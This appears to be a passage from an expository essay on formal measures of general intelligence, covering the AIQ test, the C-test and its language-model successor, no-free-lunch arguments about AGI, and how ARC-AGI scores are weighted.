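In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) keep the average over environments but change which environments it includes. They wanted an "anytime" test, which the examiner can stop at any time and which gives a more precise score the longer it runs. A short test has room for only a few environments, so each one has to be informative. They require environments to discriminate between agents, to react immediately, and to be balanced in their expected scores. Legg and Hutter's complicated environment that always gives full reward would fail the first requirement.

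The test also adapts to the agent, giving more complex environments to more capable agents. Complex environments count for more than they do in Υ. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe see this approach as resolving the dilemma between simple and complex environments, and it does avoid wasting a strong agent's time on trivial tasks.

Their adaptive test needs a scale of difficulty, which they base on a computable measure of complexity. The scale is only approximate, because a more complex environment is not always harder. The test also depends on the choice of universal machine, since they say it measures general intelligence if "unbiased universal machines" generate the environments. Requiring immediate reactions excludes the environments that demand long-range planning, where an action matters only much later. Hibbard objected in 2011 that their measure uses a finite number of environments and so cannot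 distinguish between agents above a certain level.

### Comparing agents by a majority of environments

Alexander's 2019 paper drops averages altogether. It treats environments as voters in an election between two agents, where each environment supports whichever agent earns more reward in it. The margin makes no difference, so a lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. With infinitely many environments, "more than half" has no obvious meaning, so Alexander needs a rule for which sets of environments count as a majority. The rule is an ultrafilter, and it must satisfy four conditions:

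- The empty set is not a majority.
- Any set that contains a majority is itself a majority.
- The environments that belong to both of two majorities also form a majority.
- For any set, either that set or the set of all the other environments is a majority.

These conditions guarantee that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. An easy way to satisfy them is to pick a single environment and call every set that contains it a majority, but then that environment decides every comparison. An ultrafilter that avoids this is called free. Free ultrafilters exist, but logicians have proved that nobody can give an explicit example of one.

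A free ultrafilter reverses Υ's emphasis on simple environments. No single environment is a majority, so by the fourth condition the set of all other environments is a majority. By the third condition, the set left after removing any finite number of environments is also a majority. Only finitely many environments have complexity up to 100, so an agent's combined results in them have no effect on its ranking.

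Alexander chose this approach because it allows proofs about how agents' rankings are related. Suppose a team acts as agent A if its first observation is an even number and as agent B if it is odd. If A beats A′ and B beats B′, then the team of A and B beats the team of A′ and B′. The proof works because either the environments that start with an even number or those that start with an odd number form a majority, so the team ranks level with one of its members regardless of what the other does.

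The choice of ultrafilter matters as much as the choice of universal machine did. Any infinite set of environments counts as a majority under some free ultrafilter. If two deterministic policies ever act differently after the same history, each earns more reward than the other in infinitely many environments, since the observations that follow the disagreement can vary without limit. If the comparison includes all these environments, some free ultrafilter ranks either policy first. Alexander accepts this dependence and leaves the ultrafilter as an open parameter, whose choice can also represent choices about risk and the timing of rewards.

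### Stating the distribution openly

Ben Goertzel makes the choice of distribution part of his definitions of general intelligence. His *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009) defines it relative to an assumed measure of how simple goals and environments are. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) introduces "pragmatic general intelligence", an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to a prior distribution over each. Legg and Hutter instead build the goal into the environment through its rewards. With separate distributions, the same house can come with a likely goal, such as tidying the rooms, and an unlikely one, such as finding a particular coin.

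A variant called efficient pragmatic general intelligence also accounts for how much computing the agent uses. If it simply divides the agent's score by that amount, an agent that scores 0.5 with one unit of computing ranks above one that scores 0.6 with three. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table. Hibbard finds Goertzel's idea interesting but sees a use for measuring success regardless of the resources used.

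Goertzel wanted to describe the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for particular environments and goals. A distribution based on the environments they meet suits that purpose better than one based on program length. But the ranking of agents then depends on whose environments are used. Suppose one agent has value 0.9 in offices and 0.3 in laboratories, and another has 0.5 and 0.6. If offices have 60 per cent of the weight and laboratories have the rest, the first agent wins by 0.66 to 0.54. If offices have 30 per cent, it loses by 0.48 to 0.57.

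## What happens when the measure is turned into a test

Most of the scores in the argument about weights are bounds from proofs or invented numbers like these. Only tests on real agents can show whether the choice of universal machine matters as much in practice as it can in theory. In 2011, Legg and Veness built such a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), and described it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

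### Sampling programs instead of computing complexity

Legg and Veness avoid having to compute K by using the version of the measure that sums over all programs, which they can sample by drawing programs at random. A plain average over N sampled programs then estimates the weighted sum:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) × (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N)

Here Vᵢ is the average reward that agent π earns in a single run of the i-th program. A program with a weight of 1/10,000 turns up about once in 10,000 draws, so it gets about the right influence without anyone calculating its weight. The drawback is that the testers know only the length of one program that produces an environment and never learn how complex the environment is.

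The programs are written in BF, whose eight instructions work on a tape of cells. They move left or right, raise or lower the symbol in the current cell by one, read, write, and start or end a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. The test works as follows:

1. Draw a program symbol by symbol until the end marker comes up. Delete obviously pointless code, such as a "+" followed at once by a "-", and discard programs that lack a read or a write instruction.
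2. In each cycle, give the program the agent's latest action and its earlier ones. The first symbol the program writes is the reward, rescaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation.
3. Discard the program if any cycle takes more than 1,000 computation steps. About 90 per cent of programs stay within the limit.
4. Run the agent for a fixed number of cycles and average its rewards.
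5. Repeat with many programs and average the results.

The third step deals with programs that never halt. No procedure can identify all of them, but a tester can treat a program that runs forever like one that is merely too slow. Legg and Veness also dropped the 2007 rule that an environment's total reward may not exceed 1, because they had no practical way to check whether a random program satisfies it.

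One very short program reads the action, adds one and writes the result as the reward. Suppose there are five symbols, 0 to 4, spread evenly over a reward scale from −100 to 100. Action 3 produces symbol 4 and earns 100, while action 4 wraps round to symbol 0 and earns −100. An agent that tries each action a few times will soon settle on 3.

An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign, and Legg and Veness run every program with both values of the bit. In the reversed version of the example, action 4 earns 100 and action 3 earns −100. An agent that acts at random has opposite expected rewards in the two versions, so its AIQ is zero whatever the programs are. An agent that always chooses 3 also gets zero, as it would under the symmetry condition that Alexander and Hutter later proposed. An agent that learns from its rewards finds the best action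 in both versions and scores close to 100.

### The scores of six agents

Legg and Veness compared six agents:

- **Random** chooses every action by chance.
- **Freq** ignores observations and usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far.
- **Q(0)** is basic Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.
- **Q(λ)** also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
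- **HLQ(λ)** adjusts its own learning rate as well.
- **MC-AIXI** is a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

The main tests used five symbols and 10,000 sampled programs per test, except for MC-AIXI, which needs much more computation. With rewards between −100 and 100, the standard error for a sample of 10,000 is at most about 1 point, and Legg and Veness used several techniques to reduce it further.

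In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order of the list, with MC-AIXI highest. Legg and Hutter had only argued informally in 2007 that their measure would order agents sensibly, and these estimated scores did order them sensibly. In shorter runs all the learning agents scored lower. The others kept their order, but MC-AIXI fell from first place because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Legg and Veness tried to modify it to do as well in short runs and failed. The length of a run can therefore change a ranking even when the universal machine stays the same.

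They also varied the power of MC-AIXI. Simulating more futures consistently raised its score, but a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of 8, at least in runs of 50,000 cycles.

### How much one machine can show

To see whether the ranking depended on details of the machine, Legg and Veness repeated the tests with tapes of 2, 10 and 20 symbols. They also lengthened the observations and swapped the order of reward and observation on the tape. The results were qualitatively the same, though larger sets of actions and observations slowed learning. They describe BF as "one data point", but it was the first and only machine they tried, so they hoped it was not a special case. This is fair, since a sensible ranking would be much weaker evidence if they had tried ten machines and reported the best.

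The variants are all similar, however. The program that reads, adds one and writes is equally short on each of them, and so are programs for many similar environments. On a machine resembling Lisp or Prolog, quite different environments could have short programs. Comparing the variants therefore tests only whether the ranking depends on the size and layout of the tape, which is a small part of Hibbard's worry. A less similar machine could still reverse the order of agents with close scores, as in the toy measure.

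Ondřej Vadinský found that even changing the number of symbols can matter. In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the tests with newly sampled programs. On the standard five-symbol machine, the agents ranked in the same order as before, and the four simpler learners scored within 1.4 points of their original results. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before in runs of 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower in runs of 100,000, but Legg and Veness's exact settings for it were unknown.

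When Vadinský used 2, 10 or 20 symbols, the agents ranked in a different order than in the original results. Every agent's score except Freq's fell as the number of symbols grew, and MC-AIXI's fell most. Vadinský suspected that the agents' settings were too finely tuned to the five-symbol machine. If so, the choice of machine would seem less important, but the original ranking would partly reflect tuning, because Legg and Veness had searched for each learner's best settings on the test itself.

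The settings can make a large difference. Vadinský tried 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI in runs of 100,000 cycles. The agent averaged 39.8 points when it planned only one step ahead and 49.5 when it planned further. A statistical analysis divided the combinations into smaller groups, whose averages ranged from 26.8 to 51.9. An AIQ score therefore applies to a particular version of an agent and is weak evidence about the general method behind it.

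In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judged the test reliable overall but dependent on its reference machine and sensitive to its settings. The differences between agents were also small, and he thought the test might not be complex enough.

Legg and Veness had suggested a second machine, the one used in an older test called the C-test, with added instructions for reading actions and writing rewards. Nobody seems to have published AIQ scores from it. Later work has added new agents instead. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two deep learning methods, vanilla policy gradient and proximal policy optimisation, on five-symbol BF. With enough training, their best scores were comparable to those of Q-learning. After short training the differences were large, and proximal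 policy optimisation learned faster than vanilla policy gradient. In *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Dvorák (2025) tested a deep version of Q-learning.

### What the random programs contain

The programs help explain the small differences between agents. Almost 40 per cent of the programs in Legg and Veness's distribution had ten symbols or fewer, though a significant share had more than 20. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

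A long program does not always produce a demanding environment. Vadinský (2018), in *Using Semantic Analysis to Improve Environments in the AIQ Test*, searched 200,000 sampled programs for code patterns with known effects. He estimated that about 17 per cent always give a random reward, so no agent can do better than any other. In another 34 per cent or so, the reward depends on the agent's action in a trivial way, as in the program that adds one. Freq can master those as well as MC-AIXI can. A sophisticated agent can therefore gain little over a crude one in about half the programs, except by learning faster or exploring less. At most about half the programs let an action set off some further process, and in those more complex behaviour could earn more reward.

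Much of the code also has no effect. In about 74 per cent of the programs, some instructions change a cell that the program then overwrites.

Vadinský wrote a better filter, which cut the share of programs with purely random rewards to 4 per cent. Average scores in the longest runs rose by 8.7 points. Most of this rise probably came from including fewer random programs, since their rewards average zero. An agent that scores 50 when 17 per cent of programs are random would score about 58 when 4 per cent are. Removing these programs spreads the scores out without favouring any agent. But the share of trivial programs grew from 34 to 41 per cent, so much of the filtered test still measures performance on easy problems.

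Researchers who use similar universal machines to generate training data have met the same problem, that most random programs produce trivial output. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) reports that only about one in 5,000 programs sampled from a BF variant produced output without a regular pattern. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a generator that learns to write programs for a BF-like machine, with added shortcuts for operations that human programmers often use.

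### The C-test and its single best answer

The C-test came before Υ. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced it in 1998 as a set of letter sequences for the test-taker to continue. They graded the sequences with a measure of complexity devised by Leonid Levin, which adds the running time of a program to its length:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(running time of p) : U(p) = x }

Kt can be computed, unlike K. Once a search has found a program with a total of 20, it can stop any other program whose total passes 20, so the search always ends. Kt can also be read as a measure of difficulty. A search that tries all programs with steadily growing time limits reaches p in at most about 2^length × running time steps, and the logarithm of that number is the quantity in the formula. Each extra bit of Kt therefore doubles the bound on the number of steps.

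In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012), for example, the sequence a, d, g, j has a Kt of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a Kt of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a series that moves back one letter at a time (a, z, y, x) and one that moves forward two letters at a time (a, c, e, g).

A sequence qualifies only if one explanation is clearly simpler than every rival that predicts something else. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives a, b, b, c, c as a sequence that fails. Two rules of about equal length fit it. "The n-th letter n times" makes the next letter c, while "one a, then each later letter twice" makes it d.

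This requirement gives some protection against a change of machine. If the best explanation is 6 bits simpler than its nearest rival and a new machine changes each complexity by at most 2 bits, the best explanation is still simpler by at least 2 bits and the correct answer stays the same. But the grades and the set of sequences that qualify may change. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say the test reduced the dependence on the machine without removing it.

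The grading also took a lot of computation. Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs. AIQ avoids that work because it doesn't require calculating an environment's complexity.

People's results on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test, which is encouraging for a test built from computation alone. The correlation does not make the C-test suitable for machines, because relatively simple programs can pass some IQ tests, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) point out in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*. Legg and Veness also note that continuing a sequence involves no exploration, so the C-test leaves out an important part of intelligence.

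### People against Q-learning

AIQ involves exploration, but it is far too long for people. At four seconds per action, a single run of 100,000 cycles would take more than four and a half days without a break. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) gave both people and a program a much shorter interactive test, a simplified version of the anytime test.

Each test had seven environments, each made up of three to nine randomly connected cells. Two figures called Good and Evil moved between the cells, both repeating the same randomly generated sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The player could see all the cells and figures but had to work out which figure was which. Each run lasted from 20 to 80 moves, for a total of 350. A player moving at random would have an expected average reward of 0 on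 a scale from −1 to 1.

Twenty PhD students and university staff took one test each, and Q-learning took the same 20 tests. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.51). The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.03, so the data are compatible with people being anywhere from about 0.09 behind to 0.05 ahead, and a large human advantage is unlikely.

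Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not regard Q-learning as very intelligent, so they concluded that something was wrong with the test. Part of the explanation is that they had chosen the program's two main settings from 400 combinations, after trying each combination in 1,000 sessions on environments of the same kind. The people had no such preparation, though they could use their experience from one exercise in the next.

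Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that the main problem was the distribution of environments. It favoured very simple patterns, and even the complex environments allowed no rich interaction, because Good and Evil never reacted to the player. They later added that people could learn nothing in one exercise that they could use in another, and that Q-learning could store nearly everything it needed in a table. They wanted a distribution that gave more weight to social behaviour and to knowledge that builds up over time.

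Legg and Veness thought the experiment departed too far from Υ to count against it, because the environments did not come from a universal machine. They suspected that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They are right that the experiment does not test Υ's weights directly, since it drew both the connections and the moves uniformly at random. But BF programs also contain no other agents by design, and nothing carries over from one program to the next. If those are the reasons people did not win, they would apply to AIQ as well.

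The result is also a problem for the search for neutral tests. To remove advantages for humans, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had avoided an ordinary two-dimensional grid, where people and many animals would be helped by an inborn sense of direction, and had represented Good and Evil with symbols that had no obvious meaning. They did not believe the resulting ranking, and their remedy was to put back some features of the world people live in.

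### Language models as reference machines

Hernández-Orallo's 2026 successor to the C-test, C-test ONE, goes much further in that direction by using language models as the reference machines. A program is an instruction in English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Its length in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to those words given the start of the sequence, so a natural phrase counts as shorter than an odd one. Its running time is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes to carry it out. An instruction that is 30 bits long and takes 1,024 tokens has a total of 30 + log₂ 1,024 = 40 bits.

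One language model generated 151 sequences, and a small one, Qwen3-14B, certified 51 as having a clearly simplest rule and a continuation it could produce with a hint. Twelve models then had to give the next five terms of each. Success fell as Kt rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The correlation was still −0.78 when running time was left out, so almost all of the predictive power came from program length.

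Hernández-Orallo also repeated the grading with two other reference machines, a rare direct test of how much the choice of machine matters. The smaller Qwen3-8B could not certify enough hard sequences to measure the strongest models properly, but Phi-4, a model of similar size from a different developer, certified 38. The table shows the difficulty, in bits, at which some of the models would get half the sequences right. Each figure is the midpoint between the difficulties at which the fitted success rate passes two-thirds and one-third.

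| Model tested | Qwen3-14B as machine | Phi-4 as machine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 151 | 153 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 144 | 142 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 141 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 102 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 98 |

The four stronger models stay far ahead of the three weaker ones on both machines, but the order within each group changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's 9-bit lead disappears, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite moves from 10 bits behind Claude Haiku 4.5 to 20 bits ahead. Some of this may be chance, because the two machines certified different and fairly small sets of sequences. But we would also expect this pattern if natural machines rank models the same way when their abilities differ greatly, but not when they are close.

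The two machines are also more alike than two arbitrary universal machines, because both learned from human writing. Hernández-Orallo concedes that the test is biased towards English and Western culture, and suggests changing the models to suit other languages and cultures. He regards the link to human knowledge as an advantage because it makes the measure meaningful to people.

Other recent tests stay closer to the original idea of a program. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) has language models write short programs that reproduce a given sequence, and scores them on how much the programs compress it. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, also grade sequences by algorithmic complexity and try to avoid human-centred questions. According to Hernández-Orallo, the models tested mostly answered with the equivalent of "print the sequence". He objects that *SuperARC* uses a fixed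 list of mostly binary sequences and does not require each sequence to have one clearly simplest continuation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) compares language models with a class of programs small enough to list in full, so every weight is exact. Sequences that repeat a single symbol have about 30 per cent of the weight in that class.

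All these tests use sequences, so they leave out exploration, as the first C-test did. A language model could in principle take the AIQ test, since the test only requires choosing among a few actions and reading a reward, but no one appears to have published such scores. Hernández-Orallo proposes small interactive games as a next step, graded by the complexity of their solutions rather than that of their descriptions.

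## What no free lunch shows about claims of general intelligence

Test scores for language models feed a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Some critics think no score could establish such a thing, because the no-free-lunch theorem already rules it out. Their argument is a relative of the one Edmonds made:

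1. Averaged over all possible tasks, every learner performs equally well.
2. A generally intelligent system would perform better than others, averaged over all possible tasks.
3. Therefore no system is generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with at least one of them.

### Testing the two premises

The claim that all learners are equal is too broad, because the theorem requires a suitably even weighting of problems and a search that never repeats a query. In the two-step bandit, the policy that repeats a rewarded action beats its rivals even though every reward table has equal weight. The claim avoids this counterexample if it is restricted to searches without repeats or to predicting unseen examples.

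A bigger problem is that the argument defines general intelligence as performance averaged evenly over every possible task, and hardly anyone uses that definition. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) collect the best-known definitions of AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One requires the versatility of a well-educated adult, another requires better-than-human performance at most economically valuable work, and a third requires the ability to do pretty much any cognitive task that people can do. None of them requires an even average over every possible task. Legg and Hutter's definition covers the widest range of tasks, but it weights them very unevenly.

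François Chollet made the same reply in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The theorem averages uniformly over every possible problem, but the tasks that matter in our universe are nothing like a uniform sample. Nearly all possible tasks are patternless and nobody needs to learn them, so failing at them is not much of a defect.

A 2014 LessWrong post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, goes further and calls the theorems uninteresting, since we only need good performance in most environments, not all. That is right only if "most" means most of the environments we expect to meet, so this reply also depends on how environments are weighted. If all environments count equally and every agent averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, no agent can score 0.9 or more in over 56 per cent of them.

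Some versions of the argument replace averages with the requirement that a general intelligence be the best at every task. No system meets this requirement, but a system can be general without meeting it, just as a decathlete can win without winning every event.

### Whether "general" means anything without a distribution

A more careful use of the theorem concludes that general intelligence is relative, not that it is impossible. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes the claim that an agent A is an AGI as

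AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where T is a family of tasks, μ a distribution over them, Π a measure of performance and B a budget of computing, time and other resources. The agent must satisfy nine axioms. The one for breadth requires it to reach a set level of performance with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn from μ. With δ = 0.05, for example, it may fall short on tasks that carry 5 per cent of the weight.

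Majumdar cites no free lunch to argue that learning ability always depends on assumptions that suit some tasks better than others. The theorems that follow don't use it. To show that the verdict depends on μ, the proof takes one task the agent does well and one it does badly, and puts all the weight first on one and then on the other. Hibbard's machine works in much the same way. (The proof is incomplete for two of the axioms, which compare the agent with a version of itself that lacks earlier training or tools. A high score on one task doesn't guarantee either improvement.)

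AGI claims do need a distribution over tasks, but a distribution with only one task is an odd test of breadth. Suppose we allow only distributions that give no task more than a thousandth of the weight. An agent that falls short on 20 tasks out of a million then fails on tasks that carry at most 2 per cent of the weight, so it satisfies the breadth axiom at δ = 0.05 under every distribution we allow. People who disagree about the exact weights could still agree that this agent is broad. Majumdar allows for this by accepting claims about a restricted set of distributions.

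The theorem titled "No Distribution-Independent AGI" is weaker than its title suggests. It shows that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest possible average over all distributions equals its score on its worst task. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks therefore averages at least 0.7 whatever the weights are. A claim of competence holds for every distribution exactly when the agent is competent at every task on the list. The theorem is much more damaging for Legg and Hutter's class of environments, which includes a "hell" where every agent scores 0.

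Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality. The proof moves a share η of the weight to a task the agent fails, and it works only if η is larger than δ, the tolerated failure rate. If δ is 5 per cent and an agent currently fails on 1 per cent of the weight, the agent still satisfies the breadth axiom after any shift of up to 4 percentage points. An arbitrarily small change can destroy generality only if the agent already fails on the full share allowed. The theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap, since its proof works only when the tolerated failure rate is zero.

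Majumdar infers that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors unless they specify the tasks. This is a fair complaint about some forecasts, but a claim that depends on a distribution of tasks can still be meaningful. A car's fuel consumption depends on how and where someone drives it, but buyers can still compare cars on a standard driving cycle. Legg's forecast that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028 is vague about which tasks count. Listing them would make the forecast testable.

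### LeCun, Hassabis and the case for specialists

This became a public quarrel in December 2025, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that the term describes human intelligence, which is highly specialised and only looks general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search many lines of play.

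Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted the practical point of no free lunch, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the distribution it is learning. But he wrote that, in theory, a general architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. He also found people's invention of chess more remarkable than their imperfect play.

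The two agree that finite systems specialise, but they disagree about whether "general" should describe what a system could learn with unlimited resources or what it can do with the resources it has.

Taken literally, Hassabis's claim about learning is too strong. A system that can run any program may still be unable to find the right one from data, and Legg had proved that no single program can learn to predict every computable sequence. Hibbard's predictors, which learn to predict every sequence computable within a given time limit, support a weaker version of the claim.

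Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors respond directly to Hassabis. They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The same is true of every finite system, including any collection of specialists. Since nearly all the problems outside that fraction are patternless, which problems a system can handle matters more than how many.

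Goldfeder and colleagues use no free lunch to argue against definitions that claim true generality, and then restate the argument in terms of energy. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They therefore classify Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible.

The restatement is a separate argument about resources, and it has two weak points. It assumes that the energy is spread evenly. If the tasks have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an agent that divides its energy in the same proportions spends seven-eighths of it on the first three. It also assumes that an agent learns each task separately and in advance, whereas a person who has learned to read can use that skill for law or chemistry when the need arises. Even if nobody can build the highest-scoring agent, Υ can still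 be useful as a scale.

The theorem doesn't settle how far specialists outperform generalists, which is an empirical question. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein structures by targeting that one problem. They expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse than a specialist at each task. They also acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they conflict.

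The LessWrong post shows how such a trade-off could work. It rates social, spatial and scientific intelligence separately and multiplies the three ratings to get a system's power. If systems rated (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all took the same effort to build, their power would be 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided system would be the best one to build. The numbers are invented, and a different relation between effort and ability would favour the generalist.

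Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed people at anything they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot. This is a very broad ability, despite the paper's emphasis on specialisation. They propose measuring it by how fast a system learns new tasks, so comparisons again depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose one system needs 1 hour to learn chess and 100 hours to learn protein folding, while another needs 20 hours for each. The second is faster if the tasks are weighted equally, but the first is faster if chess has more than about 81 per cent of the weight. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and call the choice of definition largely orthogonal to their argument. That may be true of their case against the word "general", but computing an average learning speed requires a definition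 of utility.

### An impossibility argument that doesn't use the theorem

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give an argument against AGI that does not depend on no free lunch. They argue that AGI is impossible because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time in one history equals the average over many histories at one moment. Their example of a non-ergodic process, taken from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth across many players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the starting amount, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has about half of one per cent of the starting amount left.

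Machine learning's standard guarantees assume that a system will encounter the same distribution of data in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails for human behaviour, and that nobody can therefore obtain the models AGI would need. Their claim is about our own world, whereas no free lunch averages over all possible worlds, so it is not enough to reply that our world has structure.

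But a learner may still perform well after the distribution changes, even though its guarantee no longer holds. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human brains respond well to non-ergodic processes, and they are materialists, so they accept that some physical systems can do it. Their argument that machines can't holds only if building such a system first requires a mathematical model of the whole process, and training does not obviously require one. They also predict that constantly renewed tests on unseen data will show that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training material. Recent results on Chollet's hidden puzzles are evidence against that prediction, though new puzzles in a known format are a much smaller change than the ones Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

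### Stating the scope of a test

Chollet responded to no free lunch by making the choice of tasks explicit. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his tests, uses his 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The definition is relative to a stated scope of tasks and accounts for a system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. Two systems can be compared fairly only if they share a scope and begin with similar priors. Otherwise a developer can get a high score through training data, and the score is weak evidence of how well the system learns.

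The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea to puzzles that people find easy. In the first two versions the test-taker sees a few examples of a change to a coloured grid and has to apply the same change to a new one. The third, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The paper that introduced it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), called it the only general test of agents that AI had not already saturated. Progress since then has been fast:

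| Test | Earlier score | Scores in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% (top competition score, 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% (competition winner, 2025) | 91.25% (Fields Model, December) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (all frontier models tested at launch, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September); 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra with a special set-up, December) |

The earlier competition scores come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and the September result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December results, in which four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize on ARC-AGI-2. The competition programs have to run offline, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the large commercial models.

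These results show that AI systems have become very good at tasks within Chollet's stated scope, but not whether that scope is wide enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

It is also hard to keep priors similar once a test is famous. Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, against about 20 per cent for Anthropic's Fable-class models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize attributes the lead to better reasoning, and both explanations may be partly right. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a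 game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Whatever the explanation, the size of the lead depends on which games are in the sample.

Testers also have to decide what counts as part of the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 under the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3 per cent, ahead of Opus 5, when OpenAI let it keep that reasoning and summarise older material. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost, but he did not accept software built for the test.

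### The weights inside a current score

An ARC-AGI-3 score is itself a composite, and its formula reflects choices like those in Υ. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the rule. Each game has several levels, and the score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1 per cent, not 10. Later levels count for more because they require a deeper understanding of the game.

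Squaring is meant to penalise brute force, but it also favours uneven agents over consistent ones. For example, in a game with two levels that each take the human player 12 actions, Agent P might finish each level in 20 actions, an efficiency of 0.6. Agent Q might match the human on the first level and never finish the second.

| Scoring rule | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, levels count equally | 0.36 | 0.50 |
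| Squared, second level counts double | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Not squared, levels count equally | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Not squared, second level counts double | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Q wins under one of the four rules and P under the other three. ARC Prize has sensible reasons for squaring and for favouring later levels, but somebody who cared more about finishing than speed could reasonably choose another rule and get a different ranking.

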